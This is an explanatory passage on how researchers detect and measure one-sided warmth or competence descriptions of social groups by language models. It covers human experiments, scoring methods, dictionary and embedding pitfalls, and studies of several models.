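Praising Pat for either warmth or competence lowered people's estimate of the other quality by about a point, compared with general praise. It also lowered Pat's score as a prospective group member when the task required the quality that wasn't mentioned. For the class assignment, Pat scored 3.96 when described as "nice" and 5.26 after general praise. For the trip, Pat scored 3.17 when described as "smart" and 4.15 after general praise.

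Two details of the set-up could exaggerate the effect. The speakers paused and said "Well" before answering, which might have sounded reluctant. The researchers reply that the pause also came before the general praise and had no negative effect there. The warmth and competence ratings also measure what participants thought the speakers believed, which is close to, but not the same as, what the participants believed themselves. However, participants did decide for themselves whether Pat should join.

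A second experiment, with 102 students, replaced Pat with Ryan or Molly and produced the same effect. The students also described the candidate in their own words, and the researchers showed only these descriptions to 161 adults. These readers again gave lower scores on the quality that the original speakers had left out, 4.18 compared with 5.10. For the class assignment, the effect appeared only for Molly. Readers rated her competence at 3.78 if the original speakers had called her nice and at 5.40 if they had praised her in general, while Ryan's scores hardly differed (4.74 and 4.57). This fits the stereotype of women as warm but less able. However, all the readers in each condition saw the same set of 9 to 16 descriptions, so a few harsh sentences about Molly could have produced much of the difference. The students themselves preferred Ryan as a group member overall, but one-sided praise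 did not harm their judgements of Molly reliably more than their judgements of Ryan.

The effect extends to politicians. In three experiments, Koch and Obermaier (*With Heart and (No) Mind?*) found that people who read praise of a politician for only one of the two qualities judged the politician lower on the other.

The targets in these experiments were all individuals. In *How innuendo shapes impressions of task and intimacy groups*, Benson, Azizi and colleagues applied the design to groups in three studies with 973 people, but they used voluntary groups and measured how much people wanted to join. People don't choose to join groups such as the elderly or heterosexual people, and readers already have beliefs about these groups that they did not have about Pat. The experiments also relied on a human speaker who could have said more and did not, and readers may not assume that a chatbot is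 holding back out of tact. Still, the results suggest that compliments on only one dimension can be harmful even when they include nothing negative.

### Stereotyping by omission

If listeners infer criticism from what a speaker leaves out, speakers can imply a criticism without stating it. In *Stereotyping by Omission* (2012), Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues asked 120 students to imagine a fellow student called Pat, whose behaviour was kind or unkind and intelligent or unintelligent. The students then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to make various remarks about Pat to a casual acquaintance.

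Students who had read about a kind but unintelligent Pat rated themselves very likely to say "nice" (5.50) and very unlikely to say "nice but stupid" (2.10). For an intelligent but unkind Pat, the gap between "smart" (4.94) and "smart but mean" (3.47) was smaller, so people were more willing to mention meanness than stupidity. When Pat was both intelligent and kind, students did not reliably favor one-word praise over the full description. They rated every remark as unlikely when Pat was neither.

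The audience also mattered. In a second experiment, 96 students considered what they would say about a Black student called Pat to an acquaintance, to a close friend and to themselves. When Pat was kind but unintelligent, the likelihood of saying "nice but stupid" was 2.89 to themselves, 2.04 to a friend and 1.57 to an acquaintance, while the figure for "nice" stayed above 5 for all three. A third experiment, with 207 students, linked the difference between audiences to people's concern about how they would come across. That concern cannot easily explain the whole preference for the incomplete remark, because students preferred it even when talking to themselves, although they may have been thinking of the researchers who would read their answers.

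Bergsieker and her co-authors then studied stereotypes of ten ethnic and national groups, using 75 years of surveys. Since 1933, researchers have repeatedly given students a list of adjectives and asked them to pick those typical of each group. The dimension on which students judged a group negatively gradually faded from their answers, while neutral and positive dimensions stayed. Students stopped mentioning the intelligence of groups once called ignorant and praised them for other qualities instead.

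Kervyn and his co-authors quote two of the modern results. The students' words for Germans were "industrious, intelligent, methodical, scientifically-minded, efficient", which all concern competence. Their words for African Americans were "loud, loyal to family ties, talkative, very religious, musical", none of which concerns competence. The German list is as skewed as anything Gemini produced, and it comes from many people rather than one. However, it contains only the most popular choices, so the students may have chosen warmer words slightly less often.

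The criticism could also have faded because prejudice really declined. Bergsieker and her co-authors accept that this is hard to distinguish from greater caution, since people who hold a prejudice learn to hide it. Their experiments with Pat show that speakers hold back criticism, but they don't measure how much of the historical change this explains.

### Where Gemini departs from people

People also give one-sided descriptions, but Gemini's are more strongly and consistently one-sided. In each of the two tasks where skew could show, Gemini leaned heavily towards warmth or competence for nearly every group. When the researchers pooled people's answers about the same groups, the results were mixed, partly because different people mentioned different things.

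Speakers leave out the dimension on which they think badly of someone, so one-sided praise should be most common for groups with mixed stereotypes, such as women and men. Gemini's answers fit this rule only in part, but it did describe women as warm and men as competent, as a tactful person might.

Survey participants rated heterosexual people high on both dimensions, so a speaker who shared that view would have no low opinion to hide. Participants rated nonbinary people low on both, and in the experiments with Pat, people had little to say about someone with no good qualities. Yet for each of these groups, Gemini strongly favored one dimension when it selected a trait and the other when it supplied keywords. A speaker who was hiding a low opinion of a group's warmth or competence would have avoided the same dimension both times.

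## How can the skew be measured?

Whether a model's descriptions count as skewed depends partly on how researchers score them. Changing the word list or the number of runs can make the same model look one-sided or balanced.

### From a prompt to a count

Measuring skew in free descriptions takes six steps:

1. Ask the model how society sees a group, without mentioning warmth or competence.
2. Repeat the prompt.
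3. Extract the trait words from each answer, leaving out refusals, warnings and explanations.
4. Assign each word to warmth, competence or neither.
5. Count the words in each category.
6. Compare the counts with those for other groups, other models and people.

Repeating a prompt helps only if the answers can vary. Ostrow and Lopez ran their elicitation prompt ten times per group at temperatures that allowed some randomness. Repeated runs like these show how much an answer varies by chance. Nicolas and Caliskan set ChatGPT's temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. They instead varied the name of the group, using 1,366 labels for their 87 categories, including synonyms, singulars and plurals. Varying the label shows how much an answer depends on wording.

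Researchers also have to decide how to treat repeated words. If "caring" appears in all ten lists for a group, they can count it ten times, which reflects what users would see, or once, which reflects the range of the model's vocabulary.

Refusals can remove a whole group from the data. ChatGPT returned only warnings for every label in the category "Black", so Nicolas and Caliskan had to leave that category out of their ChatGPT analysis.

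### Share, direction and balance

Suppose a model gives n trait words for a group, of which w concern warmth and c concern competence. Three numbers describe the result:

warmth representativeness = w ÷ n

competence representativeness = c ÷ n

balance = (w − c) ÷ (w + c)

Balance is +1 if there are warmth words but no competence words, −1 if there are competence words but no warmth words, and 0 if the two are equally common. Other words do not affect it.

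Direction needs a separate calculation. Nicolas and Caliskan give each word +1 if it is high on its dimension and −1 if it is low, and then take the average:

warmth direction = (high-warmth words − low-warmth words) ÷ w

Competence direction works the same way. The following table applies these formulas to five invented groups, each with 50 trait words.

| Group | Warmth words | Competence words | Warmth share | Competence share | Balance | Warmth direction | Competence direction |
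|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 high | 2 high | 60% | 4% | +0.875 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 2 high | 30 high | 4% | 60% | −0.875 | +1 | +1 |
| C | 16 high | 16 low | 32% | 32% | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| D | 32 high | None | 64% | 0% | +1 | +1 | Undefined |
| E | 3 high | None | 6% | 0% | +1 | +1 | Undefined |

Groups A and B have the same direction score because every warmth or competence word used for them is high. Measuring only direction would show no difference between them, although one description is almost entirely about kindness and the other almost entirely about skill. Group C has a mixed stereotype, warm but incompetent, and its balance is 0 because the description covers both dimensions equally.

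Group D has no competence direction because there are no competence words to average. Nicolas and Caliskan treat a word that is not about a dimension as missing data for that dimension. Recording a 0 instead would make group D look average in competence, even though none of the model's words for the group were about competence.

Group E has the same balance score as group D, but its score is based on three words instead of 32. A balance score therefore means little without the number of words it is based on.

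### Trait dictionaries

Sorting words by hand is slow, and people may disagree about how to sort them, so researchers often use dictionaries of trait words instead. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) built a widely used set in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*.

The researchers started with seed words from the psychological literature, paired with their opposites, such as "friendly" and "unfriendly" for sociability. Words from the literature alone covered only 20% of the descriptions that Americans gave of social groups in their own words. The researchers then added related words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, rechecking the coverage after each round. The final dictionaries covered over 80%. According to Ostrow, they contain 14,447 words in 28 categories.

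The 80% coverage is for all the categories together, including status and political or religious beliefs, not for warmth and competence alone. Coverage also depends on the text. The dictionaries matched short descriptions by Americans well, but a model may use different words.

The warmth and competence lists differ in length. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2021), which used an early version of the dictionaries, gives their sizes.

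| Category | High words | Low words |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability (warmth) | 482 | 423 |
| Morality (warmth) | 460 | 1,750 |
| Assertiveness (competence) | 444 | 265 |
| Ability (competence) | 579 | 301 |

The warmth list has almost twice as many words as the competence list, mainly because it includes so many words for immorality. The numbers of words for high warmth and high competence are about equal, at 942 and 1,023. The difference should therefore matter little for flattering descriptions, but an insulting text has more chances to match a warmth word than a competence word. This effect may be smaller than one would expect from the totals, because many of the extra words, such as "henchman", are rare.

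According to the thesis, Ostrow counted only dictionary words with a positive link to a dimension, so "friendly" would count towards warmth but "unfriendly" would not. The resulting percentages are shares of high-warmth and high-competence words. This is narrower than representativeness, which also includes low-warmth and low-competence words. A description such as "kind, gentle, incompetent, lazy" would contain two warmth words and no competence words, so a mixed stereotype would look completely skewed towards warmth. Nicolas and colleagues had made a similar criticism of an older dictionary, which included "friendly" but not "unfriendly".

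The rule probably affected the human results more than Gemini's. Survey participants often called women "weak", which suggests low competence, while Gemini's most frequent words for women were nearly all favourable or neutral. If the count left out participants' negative words, it made their descriptions look more one-sided than they were, which made the contrast with Gemini look smaller.

### Sorting the remaining words by similarity

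The dictionary's warmth and competence lists contained only 45% of the distinct words in Ostrow and Lopez's data. The researchers used embeddings for the rest. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors.

Ostrow and Lopez used an OpenAI model to compute a vector for every word. They averaged the vectors of their eleven warmth traits to get a single warmth vector, and did the same for competence. Then they compared each remaining word with both averages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

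similarity = (V · C) ÷ (‖V‖ × ‖C‖)

Here V is the word's vector, C is the average vector for warmth or competence, V · C is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖V‖ and ‖C‖ are their lengths. Each word went to the dimension with the higher similarity if that similarity was above 0.55, and otherwise counted as "other".

The researchers chose 0.55 because it agreed best with the dictionary. Even the best cut-off can misclassify many words, and a word near it counts either fully or not at all. A word that scores 0.56 for warmth and 0.57 for competence counts fully as a competence word. If a model uses that word in all ten of its lists, a difference of 0.01 in similarity adds ten words to the competence count.

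Another weakness is that both averages contain only positive traits. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so the vectors for "incompetent" and "competent" can be close together. The method may therefore pick up some of the negative words that the dictionary rule left out, but not reliably.

In a 2021 study, Fraser and her co-authors averaged the embeddings of the seed words at each end of a dimension, such as warm and cold, and placed all other words on the line between the two averages. With the best of five sets of embeddings, this put words at the correct end about 85% of the time for warmth and 86% for competence. The same team used a newer language model in *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) and reached an average of 95% across six narrower dimensions.

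Both figures measure how well a program can identify a word's direction ("friendly" or "unfriendly") when it is given that the word concerns warmth. To measure skew, a program must also identify whether a word concerns warmth or competence, and neither test covered this.

Random mistakes of that second kind hide skew. If a program puts a fraction e of the warmth words under competence, and the same fraction of the competence words under warmth, the measured balance becomes:

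measured balance = (1 − 2e) × true balance

With an error rate of 15%, group A's balance would fall from 0.875 to about 0.61. Random errors shrink the balance but do not reverse it. If the method puts the same common word on the wrong side every time, the error is systematic and can shrink or reverse the balance.

### "Brave", "resilient" and other ambiguous words

Words such as "brave", "courageous" and "resilient" probably cause systematic error. The dictionaries place "bravery" under assertiveness and so count it as a competence word, but calling someone brave for living openly as nonbinary implies little about how well they do their job.

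One such word can create skew. Suppose a model's lists for a group contain four clear warmth words, four clear competence words and ten uses of "brave". If "brave" counts as competence, the balance is (4 − 14) ÷ 18, or about −0.56, which looks like a strong lean towards competence. If "brave" counts as neither, the balance is 0.

Counting "resilient" as a competence word can also hide skew. Suppose another group gets twelve clear warmth words, no clear competence words and ten uses of "resilient". The balance is (12 − 10) ÷ 22, or about +0.09, if "resilient" counts as a competence word, and +1 if it is left out.

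Ostrow suggests that the apparent link between nonbinary people and competence may come from words about bravery. If so, Gemini's switch from warmth to competence for this group would partly result from how the words were coded.

Researchers can check how much the balance depends on ambiguous words by calculating it three times, counting those words as competence, as warmth and as neither. If the sign changes, the data do not support a claim about which dimension the model uses more.

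Some words belong in both lists. Nicolas and Caliskan count such a word once for warmth and once for competence. Counting the word twice leaves w − c unchanged but increases w + c, which moves the balance towards 0. Ostrow and Lopez's similarity step allows only one dimension per word, so the two methods can give different results for the same text.

### Scores instead of categories

A lexicon with numerical scores avoids forcing each word into one category. *Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025) provides such scores for over 26,000 English words. Hundreds of online workers rated how strongly people associate each word with trust and with sociability, on scales from −3 to 3. After quality checks, the average word had about eight ratings for sociability and eleven for trust. When Mohammad split the ratings into random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.94 or higher.

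A word's warmth score is its trust score or its sociability score, whichever is further from zero. "Uplifting", for example, scored 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth score is 3. The competence scores come from an older lexicon of "dominance", which Mohammad treats as another name for competence.

Mohammad criticises the automatic expansion behind the 2021 dictionaries because near-synonyms, such as "skinny" and "slender", can have very different associations. Human ratings avoid this problem, but taking the stronger of two scores makes it easy for a word to count as warm or cold, and only 10.5% of the words in the lexicon are neither. A researcher who counted all the rest as warmth words would find warmth almost everywhere.

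Stricter cut-offs help, but warmth and competence still have different baselines. For each dimension, Mohammad subtracted the share of low-scoring words from the share of high-scoring words in 3.1 million tweets, and the average was about 0.50 for warmth and 0.14 for competence. Because tweets in general score higher on warmth, a fair test of skew would compare a group's scores with these averages, or with other groups' scores, instead of comparing its warmth score with its competence score.

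Mohammad also warns against drawing conclusions about single sentences from the scores of their words, and recommends using hundreds or thousands of words. A lexicon could still help sort Ostrow and Lopez's keywords, but each group has too few of them for the kind of comparison Mohammad recommends.

### Whole sentences

Word counts work best on lists of adjectives. In stories and conversations they miss negation and sarcasm, so "not exactly a genius" can count as praise. Writers can also insult someone's competence without using a competence word. In one social media post, for instance, the writer asks believers in a god to leave a meeting so that it can continue for "the grown ups only".

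That post is in a dataset that Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum released with *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* in January 2026. The dataset has 1,633 pairs of a sentence and a target, the person or group the sentence is about. Four to seven people rated each pair for trust, sociability and competence on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave the post about believers 0 for trust and −3 for competence.

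People agreed least about competence. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. Programs were also least accurate on competence. On the seven-point scale, the best programs matched the human score exactly 43% of the time for trust, 46% for sociability and 36% for competence, and they were usually within one point. The test included GPT-5.2, which newer language models have since overtaken. Better models may come closer to the average human score, but the people whose ratings make up that average would still disagree with each other.

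Lower accuracy in detecting competence makes skew harder to measure. If a program misses a larger share of the competence content than of the warmth content, balanced text will seem to lean towards warmth.

The dataset has two other limits for measuring skew. About 70% of the pairs concern three politicians (Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Barack Obama), and the only groups are women, religious people, atheists and climate activists. Raters also used a score of 0 both for a neutral judgement and for a sentence with no information about the dimension. Skew is about missing information, so a dataset designed to detect it would need a separate label for "not mentioned".

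### Skew within an answer and across answers

A balance of 0 can come from two different sets of answers. Suppose two models each produce ten lists of five words about a group, and each uses 25 warmth words and 25 competence words in total. Every list from the first model has three words of one kind and two of the other. The second model produces five lists of only warmth words and five of only competence words.

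Skew across answers means that a model repeatedly favours the same dimension for a group. The second model has skew within its answers but not across them. Each of its lists favours one dimension, but which one varies from list to list.

A researcher can measure skew across answers by calculating the balance of all the words together. To measure skew within answers, they can calculate the balance of each list, ignore the plus or minus sign, and take the average. In the example, this average is 0.2 for the first model and 1 for the second.

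Short lists score well above 0 by chance. If each of five words were equally likely to concern warmth or competence, the average within-answer score would be about 0.38. If only three of the five words concerned either dimension, it would be 0.5. A researcher therefore has to compare the score with the score expected by chance for lists of the same length.

Very strong skew across answers guarantees skew within most of them. If the 50 words for group A came from ten lists, the two competence words could appear in at most two lists, so at least eight would have none. But skew within most answers does not guarantee skew across them, as the second model shows.

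Each answer in the selection task is a single word, so the task can only measure skew across answers. In the elicitation task, the within-answer score allows a fairer comparison with people because it compares one person's list with one list from a model, instead of pooling different respondents. Ostrow and Lopez's charts combine all the keywords for each group, so they are mainly evidence of skew across answers.

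### How certain is a small sample?

If a model picks a warmth trait ten times out of ten, it might still pick a competence trait on the eleventh run. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values for the model's underlying rate. When all n picks are on the same side, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is:

lower limit = n ÷ (n + 3.84)

The number 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. A longer version of the formula covers results that are not unanimous.

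| Warmth picks | Plausible range for the underlying rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |

If a model picks warmth over competence in all ten runs, it clearly has a preference, but it could still favour competence in more than a quarter of its answers over the long run. It would take 73 unanimous picks to raise the lower limit on its long-run rate of choosing warmth to 95%. Ten runs are therefore too few to establish that a model almost never mentions the other dimension.

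These ranges apply to one wording of the prompt. Ostrow and Lopez combined two wordings of the selection question, and a model could favour warmth under one and competence under the other.

Keywords need even more caution, because words in the same list tend to be correlated. Of Group A's 32 words about warmth or competence, 30 were about warmth. If all 32 were independent, the group's balance would plausibly lie between about 0.60 and 0.97. If the words within each list were correlated at 0.5, they would be only as informative as about 15 independent words, and the range would widen to between about 0.42 and 0.98. Researchers can allow for this by treating the list, not the word, as the unit of analysis.

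### Why ratings miss the skew

Ratings avoid the problem of sorting words, but they also remove the evidence of skew. In *STEREOMAP*, Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) asked three language models to rate social groups from 1 to 5 on traits such as "friendly". They combined the results of ten runs, averaged the ratings into one score for warmth and one for competence, and sorted the groups into five clusters by score. They then tested whether the warmth and competence scores differed within each cluster.

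Like any rating task, this design can find mixed stereotypes but cannot detect when a model leaves out a dimension. A model could rate groups A and B at 4 for warmth and 4 for competence, since everything it wrote about either group was favourable. The ratings would not show the groups' opposite balances of +0.875 and −0.875. More runs would not help, because they would only make the two averages more precise.

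Ratings and free descriptions can also differ on whether a group ranks high or low on a trait. Fraser and colleagues (2024) compared ratings of ten occupations with adjectives that the same people wrote. Farmers ranked last for assertiveness in the ratings but second in the adjectives. Even good ratings are therefore a poor substitute for counting what people or models mention unprompted.

In *StereoMap*, the models also gave five keywords for each group. Jeoung and colleagues sorted these with the 2021 dictionaries and compared the results between clusters of groups. Such keywords could reveal skew if researchers analysed each group separately. Combining them by cluster can hide it, because a group with only warmth words and a group with only competence words would look balanced together.

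## Do other models and other groups show it?

In Ostrow and Lopez's study, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 answered many of the same questions as Gemini but gave more mixed descriptions, so one-sided description was not a general feature of 2024 models. Other researchers have since tested dozens of models for stereotypes about groups including vegans, nurses and residents of Shanghai. Many found tilts or mixed stereotypes, but few used a method that could have detected skew.

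### Free descriptions by ChatGPT and SBERT

The closest test comes from Nicolas and Caliskan, who asked GPT-3.5 for 50 characteristics per label across 87 social categories and counted how many concerned warmth or competence. They also studied SBERT, a model that turns text into embeddings but does not generate text. To find SBERT's associations with nurses, for example, they compared the embedding of "nurse" with those of 27,075 general words, removed near-synonyms, and kept the 50 most similar words. They sorted both models' words with the same dictionaries.

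Their main question was how far the direction of a group's stereotype (high or low) predicts its representativeness (the share of words about that dimension). They fitted a curve that predicted the share from the direction and its square. The squared term allows for the possibility that any extreme stereotype, good or bad, attracts more words. The curve explained these percentages of the variation in share:

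| Model and prompt | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, group labels | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| SBERT, group labels | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| ChatGPT, surnames | 36.6% | 26.5% |
| SBERT, surnames | 4.5% | 12.1% |

For group labels, then, whether a model describes a group as competent or incompetent does little to predict how often it brings up competence. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, because a count of 50 words is imprecise. The percentages also do not measure skew. They would be low if a model's descriptions were all slightly lopsided in unpredictable ways, and could be just as low if they were extremely lopsided.

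The curve doesn't capture some differences between groups that score about the same on warmth or competence. ChatGPT's words placed welfare recipients and unemployed people about equally low on warmth, but a far larger share of the words for welfare recipients concerned warmth. White-collar and blue-collar workers came out about equally competent, but a larger share of the words for white-collar workers concerned competence. Women and men scored similarly on warmth, but a larger share of the words for women concerned it.

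Nicolas and Caliskan give these gaps in standard deviations, and some are very large, such as 3.57 for competence between white-collar and blue-collar workers. Competence may still appear in descriptions of blue-collar workers, because a gap of a few percentage points can be several standard deviations wide if different labels for the same category produce nearly the same share.

The surname results include the shares themselves, which are enough to calculate the balance, which runs from −1 (only competence words) to +1 (only warmth words).

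| Surnames | ChatGPT: warmth / competence | Balance | SBERT: warmth / competence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21% / 34% | −0.24 | 11.8% / 4.0% | +0.49 |
| Hispanic | 36% / 31% | +0.07 | 8.1% / 2.7% | +0.50 |
| White | 41% / 43% | −0.02 | 14.7% / 6.6% | +0.38 |

At most, ChatGPT's word lists lean toward warmth or competence while including both. Even for Asian surnames, a typical list of 50 words had about ten warmth words and 17 competence words.

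SBERT comes closer to a skew. Its lists for Asian and Hispanic surnames had about three warmth words for every competence word. But the counts are small, with a list for a Hispanic surname containing about four warmth words, one or two competence words and more than 40 words about neither. The dictionaries may also explain part of the skew, since they contain far more words for low warmth than for low competence, and most of SBERT's warmth words for these surnames were negative.

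### How closely the models match people

For a human comparison, Nicolas and Caliskan asked 1,790 Americans to write four characteristics for each of three groups, then correlated the human and model scores for each label.

| Measure | ChatGPT and people | SBERT and people |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth direction | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Competence direction | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Warmth share | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Competence share | 0.50 | 0.22 |

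ChatGPT therefore tended to bring up competence for the same groups as people did. About 11 people described each label, giving only around 44 words per label, so noise in the human data probably lowered all of these correlations.

However, a correlation cannot show whether a model exaggerates, because a model could agree with people about which groups are warm and still give much more one-sided descriptions. Suppose people's warmth shares for teachers, lawyers and engineers were 40%, 30% and 20%, and a model's were 80%, 40% and 0%. The correlation would be 1, even though the model never mentioned engineers' warmth.

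Even a tilt can affect how a model evaluates a group. Nicolas and Caliskan also asked ChatGPT how positively American society views each group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among groups with a large share of competence words, those with a higher competence direction tended to get better ratings (a coefficient of 0.345). Among groups with a small share, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero (0.064). People show a similar pattern.

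### Fourteen kinds of content in three models

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, gave the same request for 50 characteristics to GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral were chatbots, while Llama 3 was a base model, which predicts text but hasn't had the extra training that makes a chatbot.

The researchers sorted the answers into 14 kinds of content, including health, appearance, emotion, and political and religious beliefs. These covered 93.5% of GPT-3.5's words, 94.3% of Llama 3's and 88.4% of Mixtral's. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral and 63% for Llama 3, so a typical list of 50 words had about 20 that were about neither.

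The following table adds up the average shares for the two parts of warmth (sociability and morality) and the two parts of competence (ability and assertiveness). The totals are slightly too high because some words belong to more than one part.

| Respondent | Warmth | Competence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.5% | 31.9% | −0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.5% | 40.8% | −0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.6% | 34.3% | −0.07 |
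| Llama 3 8B | 42.3% | 37.4% | +0.06 |

Averaged over 87 categories, all three models are close to an even balance of warmth and competence, though the chatbots lean slightly towards competence and Llama 3 slightly towards warmth. One-sided descriptions of individual groups could cancel out in these averages.

The results for individual groups suggest tilt. GPT-3.5 wrote more about sociability for women and more about assertiveness for men. Many of its words for heterosexual people described them as ordinary, such as "average" and "normal". "Normal" was also among Gemini's most frequent keywords for heterosexual people, so Gemini was not unusual in using that word.

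GPT-3.5 also used more words about sociability and fewer about ability later in its lists. Sociability accounted for 7.8% of first words and 17.5% of fiftieth words. People's lists show the same shift, so Ostrow and Lopez's five-word lists may have slightly favoured competence. Nicolas and Caliskan found that the shift was too small to change the overall ranking of the 14 kinds of content, so it could make a list favour one dimension but could hardly explain the absence of the other.

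The models resembled people much more in what they wrote about than in how positive they were. Across the 14 kinds of content, the models' average shares correlated with people's at 0.94 to 0.96. For valence (how positive the words were), the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.27. On a scale from −1 to 1, average valence was 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.26 for Mixtral, but close to zero for Llama 3, the only model without chatbot training.

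### Ratings of 34 regions by newer models

Evidence on more recent models comes mostly from other kinds of tasks. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on stereotypes about the residents of 34 Chinese regions, which by the paper's count include Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Three models were Chinese (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2) and three American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The Gemini model is a later relative of the one Ostrow and Lopez tested.

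Each prompt was in Chinese and had the model rate its "default impression" of a region's residents on one trait, from 1 to 5. The four warmth traits were friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring, and the four competence traits were capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition. The researchers ran each prompt five times and averaged the ratings.

In all six models, regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings. The rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.56 for Gemini to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and only GPT-5.4's was too weak to rule out chance. The correlations for GLM (−0.55) and Qwen (−0.54) were nearly the same as Gemini's, so the trade-off is not limited to Google's models.

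The averages for three regions show what the trade-off looks like, with warmth first and competence second in each cell.

| Region | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 3.4 / 4.3 | 2.7 / 4.8 | 2.6 / 4.4 | 3.1 / 4.4 |
| Tibet | 4.3 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 2.9 | 3.9 / 2.1 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Shandong | 4.1 / 3.8 | 4.3 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 4.0 | 4.4 / 3.6 |

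Shanghai and Tibet have opposite mixed stereotypes. Shandong, a coastal province, scores well on both warmth and competence in all four models, so a high score on one did not always come with a low score on the other.

The models also ranked the regions similarly. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth.

Wealth may explain part of the trade-off. Across the 31 mainland regions, a region's total economic output (GDP) had an average correlation of 0.81 with its competence rating and −0.33 with its warmth rating. This fits the proposal by Fiske and her co-authors that people see high-status groups as competent. A rough calculation shows how much GDP could account for. If GDP were the only link between Gemini's two ratings, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with GDP:

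0.76 × (−0.54) ≈ −0.41

The actual figure was −0.56, so GDP could account for much of Gemini's trade-off but probably not all of it. The comparison is approximate because the GDP figures leave out Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

### Why a trade-off in ratings is not skew

The models had to give every region four warmth ratings and four competence ratings, so these correlations cannot show whether a model would leave out one dimension, though they may resemble a milder form of Gemini 1.5 Flash's one-sided descriptions.

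The correlation of −0.56 also describes the whole set of regions, so it doesn't measure skew, which concerns what a model writes about one group. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it could still be −0.56 if all the ratings were between 3.9 and 4.1. A model with those ratings would rate every region as both warm and competent, and might well mention both when describing one.

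The regional study is therefore good evidence of mixed stereotypes in recent models and no evidence either way about skew.

### Forced choices between regions

Di and colleagues also gave the models nine decision tasks, three each on education, work and social life. Each prompt described two people who were identical except for their home region, and the model had to choose one, for example as the more promising graduate student or as a long-term romantic partner. Every pair of regions appeared in both orders, for a total of 10,098 prompts per model. A region's score on a task was the share of its comparisons in which the model chose the person from that region.

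In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. In the other 34, the win rates of the most and least successful regions differed by at least 0.76.

The standard deviation of a model's scores would be 0.30 if it ranked all 34 regions and always chose the higher one, and about 0.06 or less if it chose at random. GPT-5.4's standard deviations were between 0.25 and 0.29 on the nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen and Gemini all had a standard deviation of 0.30 on every education task, so their choices about education were about as consistent as a strict ranking.

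However, consistent choices don't necessarily reflect a strong preference. The prompts required the models to choose even if the two people seemed equally suitable, so a very slight preference for Shanghai over Tibet could decide every choice between them. Gemini 1.5 Flash's trait selections are ambiguous in the same way.

People from regions that the models rated as warmer had no clear advantage when the models chose a romantic partner, a collaborator or a trusted person. Regions with higher incomes had slightly lower warmth ratings on average (a correlation of −0.31 with income), but people from them were chosen more often (0.72).

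The work scores are harder to interpret. One of the three work tasks asked which person was more likely to have a low-prestige job, such as cleaner or delivery courier, and another asked about high-prestige jobs, such as physician or investment manager. The researchers averaged the three tasks, so a region's work score rose whether its people were chosen as likely cleaners or as likely physicians. The average correlation of 0.76 between GDP and this score therefore does not simply reflect favouritism towards rich regions.

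### Women and men in letters, stories and images

Gender is the most studied case, and studies usually find that models tend to emphasize warmth when describing women and competence when describing men. In 2023, Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and Alpaca, a smaller open model, write reference letters for women and men. The title of their paper, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, sums up the difference they found. In a follow-up, Wan and Chang studied agentic language, which presents a person as someone who leads and gets things done. They found that gender gaps in such language tended to be larger in texts by language models than in texts by people.

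The main result of a 2026 study by Wölfle and Schmuck, who assessed warmth and competence stereotypes in ratings, stories and images from ChatGPT models, was also a larger gap than people's. Lee reports in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* that women and men differed more in ChatGPT's output than in human-generated content. Comparing models with people matters because there are no official statistics on character traits. As In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* explains, researchers can check the share of women among fictional pilots against a census, but not how kind or clever women and men are.

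Amplification makes skew more plausible, since a bias toward one dimension that kept growing would eventually leave no words for the other. But a wider gap between women and men does not show that this has happened. If people used 50% warmth words for women and 40% for men, and a model used 60% and 30%, the gap would triple, but the remaining 40% of words for women and 70% for men could still describe competence.

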